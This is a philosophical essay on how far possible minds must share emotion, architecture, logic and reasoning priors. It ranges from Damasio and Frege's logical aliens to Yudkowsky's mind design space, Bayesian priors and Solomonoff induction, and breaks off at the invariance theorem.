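If Dreyfus is right that a creature's needs and body determine what stands out to it, minds are less alike in their concepts. A flying alien that never eats, for example, would notice different things in a kitchen than a human would. How far intelligence depends on having a body is disputed. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds the claim well supported in cognitive science but more contested than some other proposed requirements, such as causal reasoning.

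### Damasio's patient Elliot

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour and the frontal-lobe tissue it had damaged. Afterwards Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance to the case. He lost his job, lost his savings in bad business ventures and divorced twice. When Damasio's team described social problems to him, he could list plenty of options and predict their consequences, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do. He also talked about his misfortunes without any sign of distress.

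Damasio concluded that Elliot decided badly because he felt too little. According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, the good and bad results of past choices become linked to bodily feelings. When a person considers a similar choice, the feeling returns, or the brain simulates it. This steers her away from some options before she has reasoned about them.

His colleagues tested the idea with a card game called the Iowa gambling task. Players draw from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties are large enough that ten cards lose $250 overall. The other two pay $50 a card, but their penalties are smaller and ten cards gain $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to the worse ones. The healthy players also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say it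 was bad.

Later experiments weakened this interpretation. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so their choices needn't have depended on an unconscious bodily signal. Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks pay well at the start, so players have to abandon an early preference. When they reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with similar damage did as well as healthy people. We also can't tell from Elliot's case whether his trouble came from the loss of emotion or from other effects of the damage. His case does show that someone can pass tests of reasoning and still be very bad at making decisions.

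A few more rules might have helped him. "If the options are nearly equal, take the first one after a minute" would have settled the filing. A program can also store a score for each outcome, subtract points for time spent thinking, and act on the best total. But somebody has to supply the scores. Facts about documents, however many there are, don't imply that a tidy office is better than a free afternoon. The defender can store preferences along with the facts, so that memory plus logic can include valuation. But neither the size of the store nor the rules of inference determine what those preferences are, so a mind's aims are left completely open.

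### Would every mind need fear?

Suppose a robot submarine is mapping the seabed when its hull starts to leak. It may sink if it finishes the map first, but it will hardly map anything if it inspects the hull after every measurement. So it needs a signal that interrupts the mapping when there is a leak, turns its sensors to the hull and puts repairs first. Fear does much the same for a human who smells smoke while reading.

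Any mind with several things to do, too little time and surroundings that can change suddenly probably needs some way of setting priorities like this. A mind that had time to consider everything would not need one, nor would a mind that never had more than one thing to do, but few of the minds likely to arise will be in either position.

This requirement leaves out much of human fear. Our hearts race because muscles need blood when we run or fight, and the submarine has no muscles. Its signal could also switch off as soon as the leak stopped, while people often stay frightened long after they are safe. The argument also doesn't show that the signal would feel like anything.

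The submarine needn't value its own survival either. If its only aim was to make the map and it has already sent the map ashore, it can ignore the leak. An observer who saw it turn to inspect its hull would be anthropomorphizing if they concluded that it was afraid to die, but they would be just as mistaken to conclude that it had no priorities because it felt no fear.

### Minsky's society and Sloman's niches

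Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent alone. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent starts others that find a block, pick it up and put it on top. Another agent would knock the tower down. If the agents involved in playing stay in conflict for too long, playing weakens and a rival activity such as eating takes over.

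Children of about five who watch someone pour water from a wide glass into a narrow one often say that there is now more water, because it stands higher. Minsky suggested that they can already judge height and width and remember that nobody added any water. On his account, they later acquire a way of managing these abilities, so that when height and width give conflicting answers, they rely on what they remember.

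This management is another rule, and an ordinary computer could run the whole society. But, as with the hundred switches, that leaves open which arrangement of rules makes a mind capable.

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, denies that there is a single best design for a mind, so capable minds may differ in how they are built. He asks researchers to study two spaces together: design space, the set of possible designs, and niche space, the possible sets of requirements a design might have to meet. A purely reactive design responds as soon as something triggers it, and it may suit an insect perfectly. A deliberative design can represent several possible actions and compare them before acting. Sloman expects most comparisons between designs to show trade-offs instead of a winner. For example, a deer can run with the herd soon after birth, when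 a human baby is still helpless, but the baby can learn far more.

A mind that solves a wide range of new problems will probably need some deliberation, because a fixed set of reactions won't cover them. Capable minds would then have deliberation in common, but most of their design could still differ. They may not even need distinct parts with separate jobs. Sloman mentions neural networks, produced by simulated evolution, that controlled robots successfully although nobody could understand how.

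Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, borrows a phrase from Minsky to argue that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is poor at most of what we do well. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. This doesn't follow, because a mind that beat us on every dimension would be smarter however we weighted them. He thinks trade-offs make such a mind impossible, since a tool that does everything can't be the best at anything. But improving one ability requires sacrificing another only when resources are fixed. A modern phone is a better calculator than a 1975 pocket calculator and also takes photographs. Kelly's argument does show that a single ranking can hide large differences between minds.

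### Shanahan's map of experience

In his 2016 essay "Conscious Exotica", Shanahan maps possible minds on two axes, likeness to humans and capacity for consciousness. Humans are high on both. The map also allows for a mind that is conscious but very unlike ours, and for one that behaves like a human but experiences nothing.

Language models are hard to place on the likeness axis. They talk like people, but Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, calls their underlying workings "radically exotic". Humans learn language by living among other speakers, whereas a model learns it from text. A user can also return to an earlier point in a conversation with a model and take it in another direction, which is impossible in a conversation with a person. Shanahan prefers to see the model as playing a set of possible characters at once rather than a single one. The axis therefore seems to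 need splitting into one scale for behaviour and another for how the mind produces it.

Arguments for treating consciousness as more memory and more rules are usually based on its function. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a perception becomes conscious when a "workspace" broadcasts it to the whole brain. Shanahan says that, on this theory, conscious processing is slow and flexible, while unconscious processing is fast but stereotyped. He and Baars also applied the theory to relevance. Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) reports their point that the original frame problem arose in systems that could draw conclusions only by formal logic.

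Engineers could build a program with a workspace, but it is much harder to say whether the program would experience anything, and the reply is weakest here. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* notes that researchers don't agree on the minimum that would be enough for consciousness. In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes that complex computation can give rise to consciousness at all. Shanahan, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, questions whether there is a hidden fact to discover. He argues that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from what we can all observe, and points out that Britain legally recognised octopuses as sentient in 2022 without anyone having direct access to an octopus's experience.

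Shanahan doubts that general intelligence requires consciousness. If he is right, an alien could reason as well as we do without feeling anything. But if flexible thinking needs a workspace, and having one is enough to be conscious, then every flexible thinker is conscious, though its experiences could be nothing like ours.

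## Whether a mind could have a different logic

An alien that felt nothing, or felt things we can't imagine, might still agree that a door can't be both locked and not locked. A statement and its denial are never both true, a rule called the law of non-contradiction. If every possible mind has to accept this law, all minds share at least one standard of reasoning. Philosophers first argued about this in connection with God, because an all-powerful being ought to be able to do anything, perhaps even make a contradiction true.

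### God and contradictions

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that God can do everything that is possible. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, follows his reasoning closely. Aquinas saw that the claim is empty if "possible" means "within God's power", because it then says only that God can do whatever God can do. He therefore called a thing possible if the words that describe it are compatible. "Socrates is sitting" passes this test and "a man is a donkey" fails it, since being a man rules out being a donkey. Aquinas concluded that it is better to say that contradictions can't be done than that God can't do them. A request for a door that is both locked and not locked describes no task for God to fail at. Aquinas added that no intellect, whether God's or ours, could conceive a contradiction, although he didn't think that God reasons step by step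 as we do.

René Descartes thought in the seventeenth century that this still put a limit on God. In his view, God freely decided that contradictory statements can't be true together and could have decided the opposite. God could also have made it false that twice four is eight. We can't conceive of this because God made our minds to fit the truths he had chosen. Descartes admitted he didn't understand how God could have done it, but he thought we could know that God could, just as we can touch a mountain but can't put our arms around it.

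Descartes was right that our failure to conceive of something doesn't prove it impossible. It once seemed self-evident that nobody could return to their starting point by travelling in a straight line, but modern cosmology allows for a space in which they could. However, mathematicians had described such spaces consistently, and Descartes had no comparable description of a world of true contradictions.

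Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz raised a different objection. He argued that if goodness and truth depended only on God's will, there would be no reason to praise God for what he did, because he would have deserved the same praise for doing the opposite. Leibniz also held that every choice requires a reason that comes before it. A God who chose the laws of logic would have had to choose them before there was any difference between a good reason and a bad one.

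### Frege's logical aliens

Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, asked the same question about creatures we might meet. In *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he argued against those who believed that the laws of logic describe how human minds work. Philosophers call this view psychologism, a term Block used for a largely unrelated claim about intelligence. If the view were right, our inability to believe an obvious contradiction would be a fact about our species, and another species might be able to believe one. Conant points out that this is Descartes's position without God.

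Frege replied that the word "law" has two meanings. A law of nature describes what happens, while a law of logic prescribes how one has to think "if one is to think at all". He distinguished the claim that every object is identical with itself from the claim that people in 1893 find it impossible to regard an object as different from itself. A survey could test the second claim, but its results would be irrelevant to the first. Everybody could believe something false, so laws about what people take to be true are not laws about what is true.

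Frege then imagined beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours and led them to opposite results in practice. His opponents could only say that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege would call the beings' thinking a "hitherto unknown type of madness", because we can also ask who is right, and that is not a question about anybody's psychology. His opponents couldn't ask it without giving up their view. They couldn't even claim that their own theory was true, rather than just compelling to creatures like us.

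Conant develops this into a dilemma. Suppose the aliens' judgements conflict with ours. Two judgements conflict when they can't both be true, so we have used the law of non-contradiction to describe the disagreement. If the aliens' utterances instead merely differ from ours, as the moos of two cows differ, we have no reason to call them judgements and haven't found any alien thinking.

In a chapter of *The New Wittgenstein* (Crary and Read, 2000), David Cerbone observes that Frege's text supports two incompatible conclusions. Frege says that we can suppose that some beings reject a law of logic, but not that they are right to reject it. On this reading, logical aliens are possible but mistaken. But Frege also argues that people need a shared logic before they can disagree about anything. If each of us used the word "moon" for a private idea, he says, arguing about the moon would be as pointless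 as arguing about whose "ouch" was correct. On this reading, beings without our logic have no judgements that could be mistaken.

The view that thinking requires logic needs qualifying, because people do contradict themselves. A traveller may believe that her flight leaves at six and also, because of a half-forgotten email, that it leaves at eight. Bruno, in *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, distinguishes occasional logical mistakes from a total violation of the laws of thought, and says that Frege's argument concerns total violation. The traveller is clearly thinking, and she will give up one of her beliefs once she notices the conflict, whereas a logical alien would notice it and see nothing to correct.

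### The wood sellers

Ludwig Wittgenstein complained that Frege "never said what this 'insanity' would really be like". In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he imagined people who pile timber in heaps of various heights and price each heap by the area of ground it covers. At one coin per square metre, a heap two metres long, two metres wide and one metre high costs four coins. If somebody spreads the same logs out to half the height, they cover eight square metres and cost eight coins. The sellers explain that of course you must pay more if you buy more timber.

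Wittgenstein imagined trying to correct people who price wood by the area it covers, by spreading out a small heap while they watched. They might see their mistake, as children eventually learn that pouring water into a narrow glass doesn't make more of it. Or they might answer that now it *is* a lot of wood, and so it costs more.

Wittgenstein's wood sellers, who price wood by the area it covers, are hard to imagine in detail. In "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965), Barry Stroud asked whether they think a plank grows when it is turned from its narrow edge onto its broad side. If so, a man might pick up as much wood as he could possibly lift, drop it, and find that he had been carrying more than he could possibly lift. We could add that a visitor could buy tall heaps, flatten them and sell them back at a profit for as long as he liked. If the sellers didn't mind, it would be doubtful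 that their coins were money. In *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, Riegelnik summarises Stroud as arguing that the wood sellers become less intelligible the more we apply our own categories to what they say and do.

We can make these wood sellers intelligible by translating them differently. Cerbone replaces their word "more" with the invented "plonk", so that a heap becomes "plonk wood" when somebody spreads it out. "Plonk" might mean "more valuable", and perhaps these people prize wide heaps for their beauty or for religious reasons. Their prices are then peculiar, but their logic is not alien. Wittgenstein himself concluded that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood".

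The philosopher W. V. Quine made the same point about logical words. A man might accept "it is raining and it is cold" whenever at least one half is true, and accept "it is raining or it is cold" only when both halves are true. The simplest explanation is that he has swapped the words "and" and "or", even though he seems to break the laws that govern them.

The wood sellers are only an analogy for logical aliens, because their belief that spreading wood out increases the amount conflicts with physics, not with the law of non-contradiction. Philosophers also disagree about whether the case is unintelligible, and Riegelnik contrasts Stroud's verdict with John Canfield's criticism of it. In *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, Philie takes Stroud's interpretation to leave a little room for difference. He suggests that we can conceive of people whose way of life leads them to say that two and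 two make five, but that we can't grasp the concepts they would be using. This resembles Descartes's claim that we can touch the mountain without embracing it, and it faces a similar problem. If we can't grasp their concepts, it is hard to see what entitles us to say that they are adding.

### Has anyone described a logical alien?

Conant argues that it is confused even to conclude from these failures that logical aliens are impossible, because that suggests we know what a logical alien would be and have found that there can't be one. Cerbone illustrates the problem by comparing thinking illogically with jumping over the Empire State Building. I can't make the jump, but I know exactly what it is that I can't do and could draw a cartoon of myself doing it, whereas I have no idea what I would draw to show myself thinking illogically.

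Conant takes his answer from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921). The words "a thinker whose logic contradicts ours" all have ordinary uses, but nobody has yet given them a meaning in this combination. Saying that such thinkers could exist therefore makes no definite claim, and neither does denying it. Frege compared mock thoughts of this kind to stage thunder, which is not a kind of thunder. Conant's answer also affects the dispute about God. Aquinas called contradictions *absolutely* impossible, which made it sound as if there were something beyond God's power. Conant thinks there is no such thing, because nobody has said what it would be.

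*The Logical Alien* (2020), edited by Sofia Miguens, reprints Conant's essay with eight responses and his replies. Some of the critics dispute his history. Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, challenges his account of Frege. According to Spinelli's review, *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, A. W. Moore argues that Descartes's remarks about true contradictions were aberrations and not his official view.

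Spinelli also attacks the conclusion itself, and says that Charles Travis makes similar points in the volume. He says Conant's argument assumes that to understand a thought, we must grasp what the world would be like both if the thought were true and if it were false. Spinelli rejects this assumption, using the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between nonsense and absurdity. "But or home" is nonsense, because the words don't combine into anything. "Round square" is absurd, but the words do combine, and we can ask whether round squares exist and explain why they don't. In the same way, Spinelli argues, we can understand the idea of logically alien thought and judge it impossible.

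Mathematical practice supports Spinelli up to a point. Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime number is often presented by supposing that there is one. If we multiply all the primes up to that number and add one, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of one. The result must therefore have a prime factor larger than all of them, which contradicts the supposition. We have to understand the supposition to refute it, even though it couldn't be true. But the proof relies on ordinary logic throughout. If we suppose that logic itself fails, we no longer have an agreed way to work out what follows. So Spinelli seems right about impossible suppositions in general, but Conant may still be right about the supposition that logic fails.

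Wannberg, a clinical psychologist, regrets in a review also titled *The Logical Alien* that the volume tests none of this on real cases, such as radical scientific change, clashes between cultures or the speech of psychiatric patients. In *Penser comme un Autre*, a French version of the review, she writes that clinicians encounter some patients whose speech seems to be pure nonsense and others who reason from mad premises. A man convinced that his neighbours are spies may infer correctly that they want to hear what he says, so his logic is ordinary. Speech that seems to be nonsense is a harder case, because we first have to find out whether it expresses a thought at all.

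Conant and Spinelli lead to much the same conclusion about how far minds can differ. Logical aliens are not an example of a radically different mind if they are impossible, or if nobody has managed to describe one.

### Davidson's argument from interpretation

From the 1970s, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't attribute beliefs to a creature at all unless we find it mostly consistent and mostly right. He called this requirement the principle of charity. He imagined an interpreter who arrives among speakers of a completely unknown language, with no dictionary and nobody to translate. The argument can be set out in six steps:

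1. The interpreter can observe only what the speakers do and which sentences they accept in which circumstances.
2. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends both on what it means and on what she believes. If she accepts "tolo" whenever it rains, it may mean that it is raining. It may also mean that it is dry, if she is always wrong about the weather.
3. The interpreter can't discover the meanings first and the beliefs afterwards, or the other way round, because he needs each to work out the other.
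4. He can make progress only by assuming that the speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them and mostly consistent.
5. Any creature that we succeed in interpreting will therefore turn out to be mostly consistent and mostly right by our standards.
6. A creature has beliefs only if somebody could, in principle, interpret it.

It follows that every creature with beliefs is mostly consistent and mostly right by our standards. Such a creature can still make mistakes, but Davidson thought that a mistaken belief needs a background of true ones. If someone believes that whales are fish, we can tell that his mistake is about whales because he rightly believes that they are large animals that live in the sea. If he were also wrong about that and everything else we know of whales, we would have no reason to think that his belief was about whales.

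Davidson's conclusion doesn't cover everything a minimal definition would count as a mind, because he thought only creatures with language have beliefs. A shop's computer, for example, may store two incompatible addresses for the same customer and send each parcel to whichever it finds first. It stores and uses information, but Davidson would not have said it believed a contradiction.

Critics object that the argument limits only which minds we could recognise, not which could exist. The first five steps concern successful interpreters, and only the sixth extends the conclusion to creatures that nobody has interpreted. Thomas Nagel pressed the objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand advanced physics or mathematics. If one of them argued that whatever they couldn't understand was not a thought, he would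 be wrong, and we might be in the same position relative to some other kind of being.

Davidson had discussed the sixth step in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He agreed that it would be unsatisfactory just to decree that nothing untranslatable is a language, but replied that we have no independent understanding of what the critic is describing. An uninterpretable believer would need a language whose sentences were largely true but which we couldn't translate. But we explain what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it: the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. If we can't translate the believer's sentences, we don't know what we are claiming when we call them true.

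The interpreter and the speaker might still share the same mistakes. Davidson answered this objection in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983) by arguing that even an interpreter who knew everything would have to rely on charity. Since that interpreter's own beliefs would all be true, he would find the speaker mostly right about the world. Davidson also held that a fully informed interpreter could discover all there is to know about what a speaker believes.

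The critic denies that last claim, so Davidson's reply doesn't settle the matter. But the critic still has to explain what hidden beliefs would be, which is hard. Nagel's example, moreover, is about concepts, not logic. The permanent nine-year-olds lack the concept of curved space, but they know that a door can't be both locked and not locked. Beings whose concepts went as far beyond ours as ours go beyond the nine-year-olds' might reason just as consistently, so the example gives no reason to expect a higher intelligence to have a different logic.

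Even without the sixth step, the argument supports the narrower claim that any alien or machine whose beliefs we could identify would share much of our logic. The argument shows less about aims. Davidson later argued that interpreters must also find much common ground in what speakers value, but we can understand a poisoner without sharing his aim, because we can see that poison is a way of achieving it.

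### The laws people already dispute

"Mostly consistent" doesn't specify which logical laws a thinker has to accept. In 1978 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a minimal principle, that not every statement is both true and false. This is much weaker than the law of non-contradiction, which a single true contradiction would refute. Putnam argued that it could never be rational to give up the minimal principle. If I tell you that the sheet of paper in a box is red and not red, I have made no prediction about what you will see when you open it. Someone who accepted every statement would make no predictions about anything. No argument could rationally lead us to accept every statement, because an argument has to support some statements against others. Putnam allowed that something other than argument might change what we say or believe, as an injury or a drug could.

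Putnam later withdrew from this position. In an essay in Crary and Read's collection, he compares the question to a riddle in which a king orders a lady to come to a ball "neither naked nor dressed", and she comes wearing a fishnet. Until we hear the solution, we can't explain what the order requires, so we can't call it possible or impossible. He came to think the same of the claim that we might one day revise a basic law of logic. Until somebody describes what would count against the law, he argued, saying that it can be revised has no clear sense, but we can't call it unrevisable either. His change of mind makes the minimal principle look less like a proven truth, but it doesn't provide an exception to it.

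Humans already disagree about several stronger laws. One is the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, don't accept it as a general law. They hold that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it in principle, and nothing guarantees that we can always prove either a statement or its denial.

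A famous short proof shows what is at stake. It aims to establish that an irrational number (one that is not a fraction of whole numbers) raised to an irrational power can give a rational result. Take √2 to the power √2. If the result is rational, we have our example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again, which gives √2 to the power 2, or exactly 2, and that is our example instead. Most mathematicians accept this proof. An intuitionist objects that it hasn't produced an example, because it doesn't tell us which of the two cases holds. (A deeper theorem shows that √2 to the power √2 is irrational.)

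Spinelli points out that neither side seriously thinks the other has stopped reasoning logically. Both accept the law of non-contradiction, and each can follow the other's proofs. Quine's example of the man who swaps "and" with "or" suggests that the intuitionist may just mean something different by "or", perhaps that we can establish one of the two alternatives. If so, the disagreement is partly about words, but it still affects which proofs mathematicians accept.

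Other logicians dispute the rule that a contradiction implies everything. Suppose a hospital's records list a patient's blood group as A and also as not A. Ordinary logic lets us infer from the first entry that either her group is A or she is allergic to penicillin, because an "either–or" statement is true if one side is. The second entry rules out group A, so she must be allergic. The same steps would prove any other statement, including that she isn't allergic. Paraconsistent logics don't let a contradiction imply everything. Many of them block the step that rules out group A, on the grounds that we can't rule out an option that the records also list as true. A doctor who used such a logic could go on relying on the rest of the records until somebody repeated the blood test.

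The philosopher Graham Priest believes that some contradictions are true, though accepting a paraconsistent logic doesn't require this. His best-known example is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Priest concludes that it is both. Most philosophers look for another solution, but they understand his view and argue with him about it. Priest still accepts Putnam's minimal principle that not every statement is both true and false.

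An alien could reject proofs that most of our mathematicians accept, or believe a few contradictions, and still be a thinker we could argue with. An alien that accepted every statement would be quite different. Aristotle asked why a man who claims to think this way walks to Megara when he believes he should, instead of staying at home, and why he takes care not to fall into a well. The man evidently thinks that falling in would be worse than not falling in. A mind that made no such distinctions would have no reason to do one thing instead of another. But accepting a logical principle is different from using it. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise grants every premise of an argument and still refuses to draw the conclusion.

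## The argument from the number of possible minds

Carroll's Tortoise is a single odd thinker. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the space of possible minds contains odd thinkers of almost every kind, because it is so large. He wanted to discourage people from claiming that all minds do something, or that none do. With a premise that he spelled out a day later, his argument has five steps:

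1. Every mind is a physical system, and what it does depends entirely on how it is made.
2. A string of binary digits (bits) can specify how such a system is made.
3. There are about two to the trillionth power strings of a trillion bits or fewer.
4. A claim about all minds fails if one of them is an exception, so it has about that many chances to be false. A claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true.
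5. We should therefore resist saying that all minds do something or that no minds do.

A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Those bits can be arranged in two to the trillionth power ways, a number that takes about 300 billion digits to write out. The argument doesn't depend on the exact number of bits. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later encyclopedia entry, starts from a billion yes-or-no design choices instead.

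Yudkowsky objected to asking what "AIs" will be like, because the question assumes they are one kind of thing. He suggested that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells at least share a molecular machine for making fuel. One reader of *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected this comparison. He argued that shared machinery doesn't make a person resemble a petunia, just as sharing the word "the" doesn't make *Hamlet* resemble a restaurant menu.

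### What the count leaves out

A general claim can be true no matter how many cases it covers. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers greater than two, and none of them is prime.

Another commenter on *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* similarly pointed out that none of the minds on Yudkowsky's list can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can do this. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. It would run for ever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if the prediction was "runs for ever", so the first program would be wrong either way.

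Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases by writing that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property". But then someone must show that a property is consistent before the argument applies, which was the difficulty with logical aliens. Once we have a consistent description of one exception, the other two to the trillionth power minds add nothing to the argument.

The same commenter thought the count worked only for properties that depend on a single bit. If the five-hundredth bit decided whether a mind liked music, half the strings would specify music lovers. A property such as honesty depends on many bits together, and we can't work out how many strings specify honest minds, or whether any do, just by counting the strings.

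The minds are also less varied than the count suggests. Many strings don't specify a mind, and Yampolskiy notes that no general procedure can pick out the ones that do. Others specify minds that barely differ. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one that has a favourite number and repeatedly replacing that number with the next. These minds could all reason identically, in which case any claim about reasoning that holds for the first holds for the rest.

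Even if we counted the different minds correctly, we would not know which are likely. Manheim (2024) shows this in *Most Minds are Irrational* by counting possible sets of preferences. Suppose a mind has a preference between every two items on a list. Its preferences are irrational if they form a circle, as when it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. With three items, six of the eight possible sets of preferences (75%) contain no circle. With ten items, there are about 35 trillion sets, and only about one in ten million contains no circle.

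The proportion of possible minds that are irrational depends on how we list them. Manheim's starting list seems to imply that almost all minds are irrational, but he points out that if he had started with a list of rankings, which never contain circles, every mind would have been rational. He also says that we really care about which agents are likely or plausible. To estimate that, we need to know how minds come about, and nobody produces them by picking preferences or bits at random.

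Existence claims can still be useful to an engineer. Arbital suggests that if most designs have a property we dislike, we may be able to find a special design that lacks it.

### The little gray man

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky claimed that for every argument there is a possible mind that it doesn't convince. The number of possible minds only makes this claim plausible, but he also explained how to build a mind that a given argument wouldn't convince.

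Suppose a transistor in a machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. We could build an almost identical machine with a little gray man under a trapdoor beneath that transistor. When the transistor is about to output +3 volts, he climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the machine rejects the argument. This breaks no law of physics, because we put the man there. Anyone who thinks a good enough argument must convince every mind has to suppose that something we didn't build in would stop the man.

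Yudkowsky thinks people find this hard to accept because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside the machine, who reads the program and can refuse to follow it. But the program is the mind itself, so there is no separate reader who could refuse.

Changing one transistor would not be enough, however. Suppose the argument is that a certain bridge is unsafe. If the altered machine says "I disagree" but drives the long way round and warns others about the bridge, it seems to have accepted the argument. The gray man would have to interfere with everything the belief affects. He could do this for one bridge and leave the machine an excellent engineer otherwise, but if he made it reject every argument that used the word "if", it couldn't do engineering at all. Yudkowsky's recipe therefore produces capable minds that reject a particular argument, but not capable minds that reject the basic rules of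 inference.

### What the Tortoise lacks

Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) is about one of those basic rules. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise asks what would force him to. Achilles adds a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and he can keep adding premises in this way forever.

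In *Created Already in Motion*, Yudkowsky says that the Tortoise lacks a working rule, so giving him another premise can't help. A mind that has stored both "A" and "if A, then Z" still needs a process that adds Z to its beliefs, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic". A rock with all of Euclid carved on it has no dynamic, so it infers nothing. In a Turing machine, the premises would be on the tape and the dynamic in the table of rules.

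Yudkowsky finds the same gap between belief and action. Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off a railway track would be "fuzzle", an invented word used where we might say "right". The mind will leave the toddler there unless it already tends to do what it considers fuzzle. Teaching it that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle won't help. A mind's aims therefore need something built in, just as its inferences do.

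The Tortoise is not one of Frege's logical aliens, because he says nothing that contradicts our logic. If he never draws a conclusion about anything, he isn't a capable mind either, because solving a problem requires drawing conclusions.

### Two reasoners and a barrel

Two minds can reason by the same rule and still disagree. Bayes's rule is a method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. We multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The rule doesn't specify our prior, which is the set of probabilities we assign before seeing any evidence.

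Yudkowsky's example is a barrel of red and white balls. Suppose it holds twelve balls, and someone has drawn four red and one white without putting any back. How likely is the next ball to be red?

The first reasoner knows nothing about the mixture, so she treats all thirteen possibilities, from no red balls to twelve, as equally likely. After the draws, she thinks the barrel was mostly red. Her answer follows from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived. Under this rule, after R red and W white balls, the probability that the next ball is red is (R + 1)/(R + W + 2), which here is 5/7. Laplace's version assumed, in effect, an infinite barrel. The philosopher C. D. Broad repeated the analysis for a finite barrel in 1918, as Zabell (1989) notes, and the formula is the same.

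The second reasoner is certain that the barrel started with six balls of each colour. Two red and five white balls are left, so his answer is 2/7.

A third reasoner, adapted from Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias*, believes that whoever filled the barrel tossed a coin to choose the colour of each ball. The table gives the probability that each reasoner assigns to red.

| Starting belief | Before any draw | After 1 red | After 4 red and 1 white |
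|---|---|---|---|
| Every mixture is equally likely | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| There are six of each colour | 1/2 | 5/11 | 2/7 |
| A coin toss decided each colour | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three begin at 1/2 and obey Bayes's rule, but after one red ball the first thinks another red is more likely, the second thinks it is less likely, and the third doesn't change his mind. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* therefore distinguishes the prior from the number 1/2. The prior includes everything the reasoner believes about how the draws are connected, so it determines how she will learn from them.

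The second reasoner is sensible if he watched somebody fill the barrel. A comment on *Priors as Mathematical Objects* contains a program for a much stranger reasoner, who always gives one minus Laplace's answer. He also says 2/7 here. But if he drew a hundred red balls in a row from a barrel that never runs out, he would put the chance of another red one at 1/102. He still obeys Bayes's rule, because any fixed way of predicting the next ball corresponds to some prior over sequences of balls. Telling him that his method has always failed may not change his mind, since he expects patterns to break.

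More evidence sometimes leads reasoners to agree. If the second reasoner saw a seventh red ball, an event to which he had given zero probability, he couldn't use Bayes's rule to update his beliefs. If he had given the other mixtures even a small probability, he would have moved towards them well before that. One commenter argued that a bad prior therefore misleads people only temporarily, except in some special cases. Yudkowsky replied that reasoners may also disagree about how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, in which case they may never agree.

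### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

One way to avoid the second reasoner's mistake is to give some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, worked out how to do this in 1964. In his method, Solomonoff induction, the reasoner first chooses a universal machine, called the reference machine. Each hypothesis is a program for that machine that outputs a sequence of observations. A program that is *n* bits long gets a weight of 2^−*n*. This weighting, called the simplicity prior, gives a ten-bit program about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. As observations come in, the reasoner discards every program that predicted something else and uses the weights of the rest to predict what comes next. No real computer can do this exactly, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

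A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so the prior depends on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x on machine U. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

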